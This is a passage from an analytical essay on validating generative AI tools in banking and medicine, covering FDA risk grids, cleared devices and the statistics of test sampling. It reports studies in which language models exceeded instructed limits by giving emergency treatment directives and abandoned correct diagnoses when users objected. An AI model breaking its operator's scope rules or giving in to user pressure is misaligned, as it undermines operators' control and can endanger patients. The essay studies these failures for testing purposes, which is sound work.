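| What it is not for | Estimating default probabilities, setting interest rates | Whether it declines when an officer asks |
| Who may use it | Commercial loan officers who have had training | Access records |
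| Which data and systems it may reach | The borrower's own file and the bank's industry notes | Whether facts from another customer's file turn up in a memo |
| What actions it may take | Saving a draft | Whether it can send or file a memo |
| When a person must review or suspend it | An officer signs every memo; the bank suspends the tool if more than 1% of figures differ from the accounts | A monthly sample of figures compared with the accounts |

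This is a much better starting point than "drafts credit memos" because a validator can act on each row. The second row is the weakest because a list of forbidden uses will never be complete. The bank thought to rule out default probabilities, but a general purpose model can also draft a legal opinion on the collateral or guess whether the borrower's chief executive is about to resign. It is safer to list the permitted uses and test whether the assistant declines a wide sample of other requests.

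On model risk management, the OCC partly brings back what the agencies left out in April. It suggests that some of the principles may be "instructive" for generative systems, and that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The reasons to adapt include how fast the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and whether it depends on a model that an outside company keeps updating.

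The OCC also lets banks classify uses by their potential consequences, how much agency the machine has and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with footnote 3, which sorts by technology, but it seems sounder. A bank might also weigh whether it can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are and how well anyone can explain the output. The OCC also provides an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

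By these criteria the memo assistant looks fairly safe. It drafts the memo, an officer signs it, and a committee makes the decision. The OCC calls this human-in-the-loop, which means a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. The looser alternative is human-on-the-loop, where a person watches the system and can intervene. But a classification can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. If officers get used to good drafts and start signing them after a quick glance, they are relying on the assistant's judgement more than the bank's records show.

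### Three ways of matching evidence to risk

Regulators broadly agree that riskier uses need more evidence, but they measure risk differently.

The table shows how the International Medical Device Regulators Forum assigns its four risk categories, of which IV is the highest.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives a clinical decision | Informs a clinical decision |
|---|---|---|---|
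| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A manufacturer can quickly find the cell for a product that handles one condition in one way. The hospital assistant may belong in category I for a question about a mild rash and in category III or IV for a message about chest pain.

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies base the level of scrutiny for a bank's model on its materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement, but a model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally counts as more material than one that does neither. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions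 that would make it material.

Although SR 26-2 excludes the memo assistant, the bank can still use the same test. An assistant that drafts memos for a $4 billion loan book has far more exposure than one that handles only loans under $250,000. The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models that share data, assumptions or methods, which is particularly relevant to foundation models. If the memo assistant and the products used by the complaints desk and the fraud team are all built on the same foundation model, a fault in that model could affect all three at once, even if the bank has rated each product immaterial.

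The FDA's discussion paper proposes a third method, a grid with two axes. One axis describes what the software does. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on that axis, and the examples below illustrate them.

| Position on the activity axis | Example |
|---|---|
| Information, non-directive | A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event |
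| Information, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action, supervised by a clinician | Starting a set of clinical orders under a doctor's supervision |
| Action, fully autonomous | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat with no clinician involved |

The other axis, from limited to severe, is the harm that relying on a wrong output could cause. This harm can matter more than the activity. Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carry less risk than a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, even if the software prescribes both by itself. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives other examples from the agency. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, ranks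 high even though the software only supplies information. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get generative AI medical devices cleared, and it is enthusiastic about much of the FDA's paper.

For a product that handles many subjects, the FDA's second axis works better than the forum's. A patient with advanced cancer has a critical condition, but a wrong answer to that patient's question about visiting hours does little harm. Unlike the forum's three columns, the FDA's grid also separates software that acts under supervision from software that acts alone.

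### The hospital assistant on the FDA's grid

Suppose the woman with the tight chest writes to the hospital four times in one afternoon. She first asks which car park is nearest to the clinic, and the assistant drafts directions. That draft seems to have no medical purpose, so it probably does not belong on the grid. She then asks what side effects her new tablets can have, and the assistant drafts a list. The list is non-directive information, and the consequences are moderate if it leaves out something dangerous.

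In the third message she mentions the tightness and asks whether the tablets could be causing it. The assistant drafts a reply that chest tightness is a known side effect and usually passes within two weeks. Most people would take this as advice to wait, even though it recommends nothing. Hall Render reports that the FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even without words like "should" and "recommend", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The draft has therefore moved towards the action-directing position, and the consequences are severe if she is having a heart attack. In her last message she asks about tonight's tablet, and the assistant drafts a reply telling her to skip it. That is clearly action-directing, and could be dangerous if she needs the drug.

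The product's label stayed the same all afternoon, neither the hospital nor the seller changed any software, and each question followed naturally from the one before. For this reason, the FDA is considering whether to judge conversational products on realistic conversations. Testing each message separately would miss the effect of earlier ones, such as a reassuring answer about side effects that makes the patient less likely to mention the next symptom.

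The nurse's review of drafts might lower the assistant's position on the FDA's consequences axis, but it does not change its position on the activity axis, where supervision appears only for software that takes action. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the agency to consider the whole path from output to clinical action, including whether a person reviews the output and how qualified that person is. The FDA has also asked whether products for patients are riskier than those for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The hospital assistant falls between the two, since a nurse uses it and a patient reads the result.

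Whether the nurse can judge the draft also matters under current law. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this test overlaps with the independent-review condition for excluding clinical decision support from FDA regulation. The two tests do not match exactly, so a favourable position on the grid would not take the assistant out of FDA regulation.

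The seller cannot make the assistant safe just by making it cautious. A draft that reassures the woman and sends her home may delay urgent care, but sending every patient with a cough to the emergency department also does harm, because it crowds the department, frightens people and leads them to ignore the assistant's warnings.

The seller still needs a level of evidence for the whole product. Say the hospital receives 10,000 messages a month and 2% of them are urgent. If the seller rates the assistant by its typical message, it will do too little testing on the 200 urgent messages, any of which could end in a death. If it rates the assistant by its worst case, the assistant will have to meet the standard for handling chest pain before the hospital can use it to move an appointment. Rating each function separately would avoid both problems, but only if the functions can be separated. A language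 model has no separate module for appointments, and a patient can ask about an appointment and a symptom in the same sentence.

### Objections to the grid

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the grid a useful starting point, but the law firm thinks it has gaps. The grid does not help a developer find out whether its product is a device. It also does not clearly correspond to the existing device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). The FDA suggests that evidence could increase with risk but does not state how much evidence each region of the grid would require.

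The missing level of evidence is the most serious of these gaps for anyone planning a test. Suppose the seller wants to show that the assistant rarely plays down an urgent message. If it tests n urgent messages and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, the seller needs 299 urgent messages without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995. If 2% of messages are urgent, the seller has to collect about 15,000 messages for the first rate or 150,000 for the second, which would take six weeks or fifteen months at this hospital. The product's "high" ranking does not help the seller choose between the two rates.

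The Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among other businesses, finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It asks the FDA for objective criteria with worked examples. Without them, two manufacturers could describe similar products differently, and two reviewers could disagree about both. The Chamber also fears that a small change in description could greatly change the regulatory burden, leading companies to design products to stay just inside a boundary.

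Covington notes that it is unclear how the grid relates to the device classes, while the Chamber does not want a product's position on the grid to determine its class or route to market. Statute already governs both, and the Chamber thinks the grid should inform only risk management and the amount of evidence. That seems sensible, but the FDA would still have to say how much evidence each position requires.

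Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices, which rates hazards by the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, harm becomes more probable as software moves towards autonomy, because fewer people are there to catch a mistake. But oversight is only part of the probability. For the hospital assistant,

P(wrong advice reaches patient) = P(draft is wrong) × P(nurse misses the error, given that the draft is wrong)

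If 1% of drafts are wrong and the nurse misses a fifth of those, 0.2% of replies contain wrong advice. If 5% of drafts were wrong, the same nurse would let through wrong advice in 1% of replies, but both products would occupy the same cell of the grid. This isn't a problem if the FDA uses the grid only to decide how much evidence to ask for, since the tests then measure the error rates. But a low position on the grid is not evidence that a product is safe.

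The FDA may take a while to provide answers. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. In the meantime, manufacturers learned what the FDA would accept by looking at the products it authorised.

### Whether the older principles are flexible enough

Some people in both fields doubt that generative AI needs new rules. Before the agencies rewrote their guidance, the Consumer Bankers Association argued that the 2011 version was still "an effective foundation" for managing model risk, including the risk from AI. It wanted clarification and small improvements rather than an overhaul. It said examiners should focus on the actual risk of each use instead of checking whether a bank had reproduced every detail of a control framework. It also wanted the agencies to confirm that the lowest-risk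 models do not always need independent review and that some uses of AI are not models. The association represents banks that would like lighter supervision, but its argument does not depend on that preference.

Later events partly support the view that existing validation principles still apply to general purpose models. The OCC's framework consists mostly of familiar requirements, such as a defined purpose, controls in proportion to risk, independent challenge, monitoring and a named owner. In medicine, Lenz thinks the two stages of the FDA's proposed competency approach, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, are essentially verification and validation under new names. A bank that took the 2011 principles seriously would have asked most of the right questions about its memo assistant without needing guidance specific to generative AI.

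The association's own letter also shows the limits of flexibility. The association reported that banks could not tell how far the guidance applied to AI, that examiners varied in how rigidly they applied the related guidance on outside suppliers, and that banks struggled to get even part of the information they were supposed to obtain from AI vendors. Flexible principles work well for deciding who should review a tool and how often, but they are less useful for deciding whether "drafts credit memos" states a tool's purpose clearly enough, or how many memos a validator should read. The 2011 guidance could leave these questions open because a scorecard's developer had already settled most of them by choosing what the scorecard would predict.

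Recording an intended use also does not limit what the software can do. If the bank writes in its records that the assistant is "not for estimating default," the assistant will still answer loan officers who ask for an estimate until someone changes the product.

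## Narrowing the product until existing methods apply

The easiest way to restrict a general purpose model to one task is to instruct it in the system prompt, which is text the model receives before each user's message. The seller of the memo assistant could add a line telling it never to estimate a probability of default. If the assistant always followed that instruction, the validator would need to test only the permitted task.

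### Why instructions are not enough

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested such instructions in medicine. They told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as a decision support tool that the FDA had not authorised as a device. The instructions allowed the models to offer supporting information but barred them from giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, particularly in an emergency. The researchers then asked for advice in five specialties, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as sepsis or an opioid overdose, and ran each scenario five times on each model.

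Both models' final answers followed the rules on preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 broke them in all 25 runs and Llama-3 in 13. When the user went on to plead for help, the failure rates were 80% and 36%, so the failures did not depend on pressure from the user. The percentages are rough because there were only five scenarios, but a failure in every run is unlikely to be due to chance. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in March 2025. Weissman told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that giving the models examples of permitted answers had not solved the problem either.

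An answer outside the permitted scope can still be good advice. For the overdose, GPT-4 recommended calling the emergency services and giving naloxone, which reverses the effect of opioids. A model that followed its instructions strictly might have done the patient more harm. The researchers judged every suggestion clinically appropriate. That judgment is hard to reconcile with their table, where Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an overdose. Aspirin does not treat an overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

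Both models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones. The closest recent studies measure something different. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, presented 19 mental health cases to 41 models, writing each case once as a clinician, once as a relative and once as the patient, without instructing the models to hold back. Across 35,055 responses, many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's consultation and lay people simpler, more hedged advice. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed eight models through conversations in which the user had announced a plan to treat themselves, and described how replies that began safely turned into usable instructions in later turns.

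A current model may well follow Weissman's instructions better than GPT-4 did, but a seller would have to measure that on its own product. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends testing explicitly for out-of-scope advice, even when the advice is technically correct. *OffTopicEval* (2025) shows how such a test could work. In one of its roles, the model is a patient's companion that may suggest checklists and reminders but must never prescribe, and the testers check whether it stays within those limits.

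### Building the limits into the product

A seller can also build the limits into the software around the model, which relies less on the model following instructions. The table lists four such restrictions for the hospital assistant.

| Restriction | In the hospital assistant | What a tester can measure | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output categories | The model only labels messages: appointment, medication, urgent symptom and so on | Hits and misses for each label | Messages that fit no label |
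| Rules for the decision | The model picks out the symptom and the drug; a table written by doctors determines how soon the patient needs care | Every line of the table | Whether the model picked out the right facts |
| Input and output filters | A separate program holds back messages about medication, or drafts that contain a dose | The share of test cases the filter stops | Wordings that nobody put in the test |
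| Human sign-off | A nurse approves each draft | The share of planted errors the nurse catches | The nurse's attention at the end of a long shift |

Restricting the assistant to fixed categories restores more of the existing methods than any other way of narrowing it. If the assistant only labels messages, its output is as narrow as that of the older models. The hospital can count true and false positives and negatives for "urgent symptom", and if the software returns a probability for each label, it can also adjust the threshold. The seller should allow several labels per message, because otherwise the assistant may label a message "parking" when the patient asks about parking and also mentions her tight chest. Patients can still write whatever they like, so the inputs remain difficult to sample.

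How much protection a filter adds depends on whether it fails on the same messages as the model. Suppose the model mishandles 5% of urgent messages and the filter misses 2%. If these errors are independent, both fail on 0.1% of urgent messages. With 200 urgent messages a month, that is one every five months. But if the filter is itself a language model, an odd spelling or a roundabout description may cause both to fail. In the worst case, the model mishandles every message the filter misses, and four get through each month. A tester therefore has to run the two together on the same messages.

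Human sign-off is the weakest of the four because it does not narrow what the model writes. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, warns of automation bias, in which a fluent and authoritative tone gives clinicians a false sense of security. Health care providers are also reluctant to serve as the safeguard. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that their associations have lobbied the FDA to make developers responsible for these products' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Providers have an interest in avoiding liability, but their argument has merit, because a nurse who can judge the draft in front of her still cannot see the error rate over 10,000 drafts.

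Further training on medical text does not belong in the table because a model specialised in this way keeps its general abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these abilities conflict with the risk management rules in EU device law, which require the manufacturer to define and estimate a product's risks.

### UpDoc's insulin app

UpDoc, a Californian company, makes a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. It is the clearest example of rules making the decision while conversational software talks to the patient. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The app works in four steps:

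1. The clinician enters a treatment plan through a web portal. The plan covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and what to do about low readings or symptoms.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. A connected glucose meter can also send readings.
3. Software in the cloud computes the next dose from the plan. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, no adjustment can exceed 20% in either direction.
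4. The app passes on the dose or, where the plan calls for it, tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or get medical help. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and directs the patient to medical attention.

The predicate was d-Nav, an older dose calculator whose users type in their readings. UpDoc listed voice and chat among the key differences in its summary, which the FDA (2025) published with the clearance letter. The comparison still succeeded because both products have the same intended use and main output, the next dose of insulin.

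The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The FDA relied on UpDoc's software records, which included a risk analysis, cybersecurity measures, and tests that traced each function back to the intended use, and on human factors studies, in which patients and clinicians similar to the intended users carried out the critical tasks. UpDoc ran no clinical test for the submission. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces the product back to a randomised Stanford trial, published in 2023, of a voice-based system for managing insulin, but the FDA's summary does not cite it.

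This seems enough for the dose calculation. The calculation is a fixed rule, so a tester can work out the right dose for any set of readings and check that the software returns it. UpDoc must keep the calculation deterministic even when it makes changes that the FDA has approved in advance.

The conversation is harder to test. Innolitics says the main remaining risk is that the language model will extract the wrong facts or send them to the wrong place. Suppose a patient says that her glucose was sixty-five this morning and the app records 165. With a target range of 80 to 130 mg/dL, 65 is too low and 165 is too high. The dosing rule might then increase her insulin when it should be reduced, even though the rule itself worked correctly. The 20% limit would make the dosing error smaller but would not correct it.

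Symptoms pose a similar problem. UpDoc stated that its product does not interpret symptoms and only lets patients log whether they have them. But if a patient tells the app that she "went a bit wobbly after lunch", something has to classify that remark as a symptom of low blood sugar before the lock in step 4 can protect her.

Extraction is at least a narrow task with right answers. A tester could record patients reporting known readings, in various accents and with background noise, and count the errors. By the formula used earlier for urgent messages, about 3,000 error-free recordings would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one reading in 1,000 is extracted incorrectly. UpDoc may have run a similar test. The FDA mentions "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios", but it did not publish an extraction error rate or identify the underlying model, model version or prompt.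 A hospital that wants to buy the app should ask for this information.

### Whether UpDoc counts as a generative device

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Two weeks earlier, the Congressional Research Service had written that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. The clearance was already six months old by then, but the FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model.

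The timing does not explain a later statement from the FDA's parent department. After the agency's August discussion paper, a department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative.

The most likely explanation is that officials classify a device by the function they reviewed. The FDA reviewed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, and a language model that collects readings does not generate the dose. If so, the company and the government can both be right, but no official has publicly given this explanation. There is also some doubt about which product the company meant. Innolitics, writing on the day of the announcement, could not tell whether it referred to the December clearance or to a newer one. The law firm Steptoe treats them as the same.

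Either way, UpDoc is little help as a precedent for the seller of the hospital assistant. The FDA accepted software that converses with patients to fill in the inputs of a calculator. It has not yet shown what evidence it would want for a model that writes the medical advice. Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each new product. Under the 510(k) route, they could cite one another's products as predicates, and the FDA would have to decide at which step a product raises "different questions" of safety. The EU is slightly further along. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, Prof. Valmed, a language model system that supports decisions about individual patients, had medical device status there in January 2026.

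### Aidoc's eleven findings

Aidoc, an Israeli maker of imaging software, restricted the outputs instead. It built its own foundation model for medical images, called CARE, and fine-tuned it to flag eleven conditions on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture. The FDA (2026) cleared the product on 7 January. A flag brings a scan to a specialist's attention sooner. The software does not diagnose patients or move other scans down the queue. Aidoc has locked the algorithm so it does not change in use.

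The predicate was an Aidoc product that flags a single condition, a tear in the wall of the aorta. To show that the new one worked as well, Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans, about half of them positive. The scans came from six US sites, and three senior radiologists supplied the reference answers. All the scans differed in date or hospital from those used in training. Aidoc had set itself a minimum AUROC of 0.95, and 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and every finding passed. These four results, at the product's default threshold, include the lowest and highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity:

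| Finding | Positive scans (of 280) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructive renal stone | 150 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Abdominal-pelvic abscess | 139 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Spleen injury | 140 | 99.3% | 98.6% |

Someone who had validated the sepsis score would find all of this familiar. CARE may be able to do more, but the product returns only eleven yes-or-no answers, and each has its own table of hits and misses.

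In its press release, Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98%, which agree with the FDA's figures. Its "up to" values of 98.5% and 99.7% do not agree with the FDA's summary, where the highest figure for both measures is 99.3% at the default threshold and 100% at some of the alternative thresholds Aidoc tested. The company also claims about a tenfold reduction in false alerts compared with the best single-condition products, but the summary contains no such comparison.

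Testing the findings one at a time also leaves out how they add up. Every false flag costs a specialist some attention, and each scan now has up to eleven chances to produce one. Take a patient with none of the eleven conditions. If false flags for different findings are independent, the chance of at least one is one minus the product of the eleven specificities:

1 − (0.985 × 0.957 × … × 0.964) ≈ 0.24

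If the false flags all fall on the same few scans, the figure could be as low as 4.3%, the rate for abscesses alone. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, and a hospital could measure it by running the software for a month without showing its flags to clinicians. As with the sepsis alerts, the share of flags that are correct will also fall where a condition is rarer than in the test. For appendicitis, it would drop from about 98% in Aidoc's sample to 48% at a hospital where 2% of scans show the condition.

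The clearance was narrower than the foundation model, so Aidoc made a separate submission to the FDA for four more conditions, including a collapsed lung and a large aortic aneurysm. The company is also working on software that drafts radiology reports. These drafts are free text, so the eleven tables would not measure their quality.

### What restriction gives up

UpDoc and Aidoc both show that restricting the product works, because a tester can state in advance the right output for the part that matters most, and methods from before generative AI then apply with little change. But restriction also removes most of what made a general purpose model attractive. The bank could have its memo assistant copy figures from the accounts into a fixed template and choose risks from a list of thirty. A validator could then check every figure and score every choice. But loan officers would have to write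 the pages of analysis themselves, and that analysis was their main reason for wanting the assistant.

Some companies instead narrow their products to stay outside FDA regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers stick to functions such as administration until the FDA clarifies its requirements. Restricting a product this way avoids FDA review but produces no evidence that the product works.

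Weissman and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, authorising models for general decision support without tying them to a specific use. Weissman thinks this would probably be easier than holding a model to one use, but doubts that anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a broad range of uses.

Restricting a product's scope also does nothing about the general purpose assistants that people already use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the makers of general purpose models disclaim clinical use while the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. According to Steptoe, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment, a health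 chatbot frequently recommended a treatment while cautioning against using it without a doctor.

Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use extends to diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should be obliged to intervene. Their argument is strongest for a product marketed for health. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot that answers questions about chest pain but also provides recipes and writes poems. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit.

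The same gap exists in credit, where a person can ask a public chatbot whether to take out a second mortgage, though no bank has validated it for that purpose. Inside the bank, tight restriction can even make matters worse. If the memo assistant declines to estimate a probability of default, the loan officer can paste the borrower's accounts into a public chatbot and get a figure there, leaving no record for the validator. A bank that restricts its assistant should therefore block officers from using public chatbots this way and log the requests the assistant declines. If forty officers a month ask for default estimates, the bank has found a use that it needs to validate or provide for in some other way.

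## Choosing test cases when inputs are open-ended

After a bank or hospital decides what a product is for, someone has to choose the test cases. An error rate is an average over cases, so the choice of cases can decide the result. If the hospital assistant answers parking questions perfectly and drug questions badly, a tester can move the overall score anywhere between those two results by changing the mix. As with the sepsis score, the result supports a claim about real use only if the test has the same mix of cases as real use. The assistant's test questions must also be in patients' own words.

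In 2024 the FDA called it unreasonable to test a generative product on every conceivable input. Its 2026 discussion paper, quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), suggests that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large even for testing on a representative sample. Statistically, the difficulty comes from messages that are rare but dangerous, and from a mix of messages that changes after the test, rather than from the size of the range. A pollster needs about as many voters in a small country as in a large one, and a random sample of patient messages works the same way.

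### What 300 clean drafts prove

If the seller draws 300 of last year's messages at random and finds no faulty drafts, the formula used earlier for urgent messages gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. That bound applies to all messages like last year's.

The same 300 drafts are much weaker evidence about any one kind of message. Only 2% of messages at this hospital are urgent, so the sample will contain about six urgent ones. The seller could instead test one message for each of 300 combinations of complaint and patient group, say 30 complaints and ten groups.

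| Group of messages | Clean drafts in the test | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages, drawn at random | 300 | 1% |
| Urgent messages within that random sample | 6 | 39% |
| One combination of complaint and patient group | 1 | 95% |

Testing one message per combination reveals little about how often the model fails on each, because a single clean draft is compatible with almost any failure rate. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1% for every combination, the seller would need 299 clean drafts for each, or 89,700 in total. The hospital takes nine months to receive that many messages, and collecting enough for every combination would take longer because patients' messages are not spread evenly.

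This arithmetic is too pessimistic because it treats the cells as unrelated. A good draft about chest pain in a woman of 50 is some evidence that the model will also draft well for a woman of 60. Statisticians can pool related cells to get tighter bounds, but the result then depends on the tester's judgement of which cells are alike. That judgement can be wrong, because a language model may handle one case well and fail on another that a doctor would consider similar.

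The overall rate also changes with the mix. Suppose the assistant gets 0.5% of routine messages wrong and 20% of rare ones, such as transplant patients' questions about drug combinations. If 5% of messages are of the rare kind, the overall rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.5%

If the hospital then opens the service to its transplant clinic and the share rises to 25%, the rate becomes

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 20% ≈ 5.4%

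The error rate has more than tripled although nobody touched the software.

### Running the same case several times

Because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, testers often run each case more than once. Five runs of 300 messages produce 1,500 drafts, but drafts of the same message tend to succeed or fail together. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case, then n cases with m runs each are worth

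effective number of cases = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.6, the 1,500 drafts give as much information about the overall rate as 1,500 / 3.4, or about 441, independent cases. More repeats of the same messages can never raise that number above 300 / 0.6 = 500. A seller who can check 1,500 drafts would learn more about the overall rate by testing 1,500 different messages once each. Repeated runs are still the only way to find messages that fail occasionally.

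The correlation between responses to versions of the same case can be high. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, or 52%, the product advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 responses came from four cases, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The product failed on 15, 13, 5 and 0 of the 16 versions of these cases. These counts imply a correlation of about 0.62, so the 64 responses provide roughly as much information as six independent cases.

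Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the product on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no failures in 128 responses. Including these cases would have made the overall failure rate 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers wrote the cases instead of sampling them. But the study is good evidence that the product, at the time, could repeatedly miss a dangerous asthma attack.

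Stable results over repeated runs can also be misleading. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that selected genes from laboratory data, reports that some prompts gave nearly the same list every time, yet a slightly different wording gave a different list. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) point out in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that a tester who reaches a model through its developer's online interface cannot verify that runs are independent.

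### What happens when testers change the wording

A test set contains only one wording of each patient message, but the next patient with the same problem will word it differently. Researchers study the effect of these differences by rewording or reformatting a case without changing its facts.

*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pathology images. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Accuracy can stay level because some answers go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong. A hospital that looks only at average accuracy will not notice that two patients with the same problem may get different advice because their questions were worded differently. Testers should therefore report both accuracy and the share of answers that change when questions are reworded.

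Typing errors seem to matter less, at least on simple questions. In *perturber* (2026), realistic typing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points on 1,172 general science questions, and extra spaces lowered it by 0.3. The test used multiple-choice questions and altered only the question text, so the result may not apply to a patient who misspells the name of a drug.

The answer options in medical exams have a much larger effect. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 2,576 exam questions, first with the answer options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost about 24 points or more. The two models trained specifically on medicine lost the most. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a smaller drop, from 76.9% to 57.0%, with seven models and 1,035 cases. Part of the drop probably comes from the questions,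 since some have several defensible answers until the options rule out all but one. But patients do not supply answer options, so a score obtained with options is a poor guide to how well the hospital assistant will perform.

Results on the order of answer options show how quickly such findings can become outdated. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), shuffling the options changed 59.1% of medical language models' answers on a set of 4,183 questions. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) shuffled the options for four newer general purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On 100 questions, shuffling made no detectable difference to accuracy for three of them, and GPT-5.5 did 4 points better. On 300 questions, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points. The studies used different models and measures, so they do not contradict each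 other. A seller has to run such tests on the model in its own product.

The newer models still made errors when information was missing. When Afrasyab replaced the correct option in each exam question with one stating that none of the others was right, the models chose a wrong answer 6% to 18% of the time. When Afrasyab deleted the description of the patient and offered "not enough information" as an option, they chose something else 10% to 20% of the time. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a related fault in earlier models, which often guessed the right answer without the medical image the question was about.

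In a conversation, the patient has further chances to change the model's answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients disagreed with the model's diagnosis over three turns. For every model but one, at least 70% of the changes in the leading diagnosis came at the first objection. The exception, Gemma-3-27B, had changed its diagnosis in 38% of conversations after one objection and in 71% after three, so a test with a single objection would have missed almost half of the conversations in which it changed. The models in *ROUNDS* also gave up correct diagnoses when the user passed on someone else's wrong opinion, and many adopted the disease that person had suggested. Ramaswamy and colleagues saw a similar effect when a relative played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the product's advice on urgency shifted in 13.3% of responses with the relative's comment and 3.3%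 without it, although nearly all the shifted advice was still clinically acceptable.

Instructions about how to answer also affect test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues made the product choose one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to that study, reports that more natural conversation raised triage accuracy by 6.4 points and that forcing a letter caused failures in some cases. The paper does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem. Because the hospital assistant writes replies to patients, the seller should test those replies.

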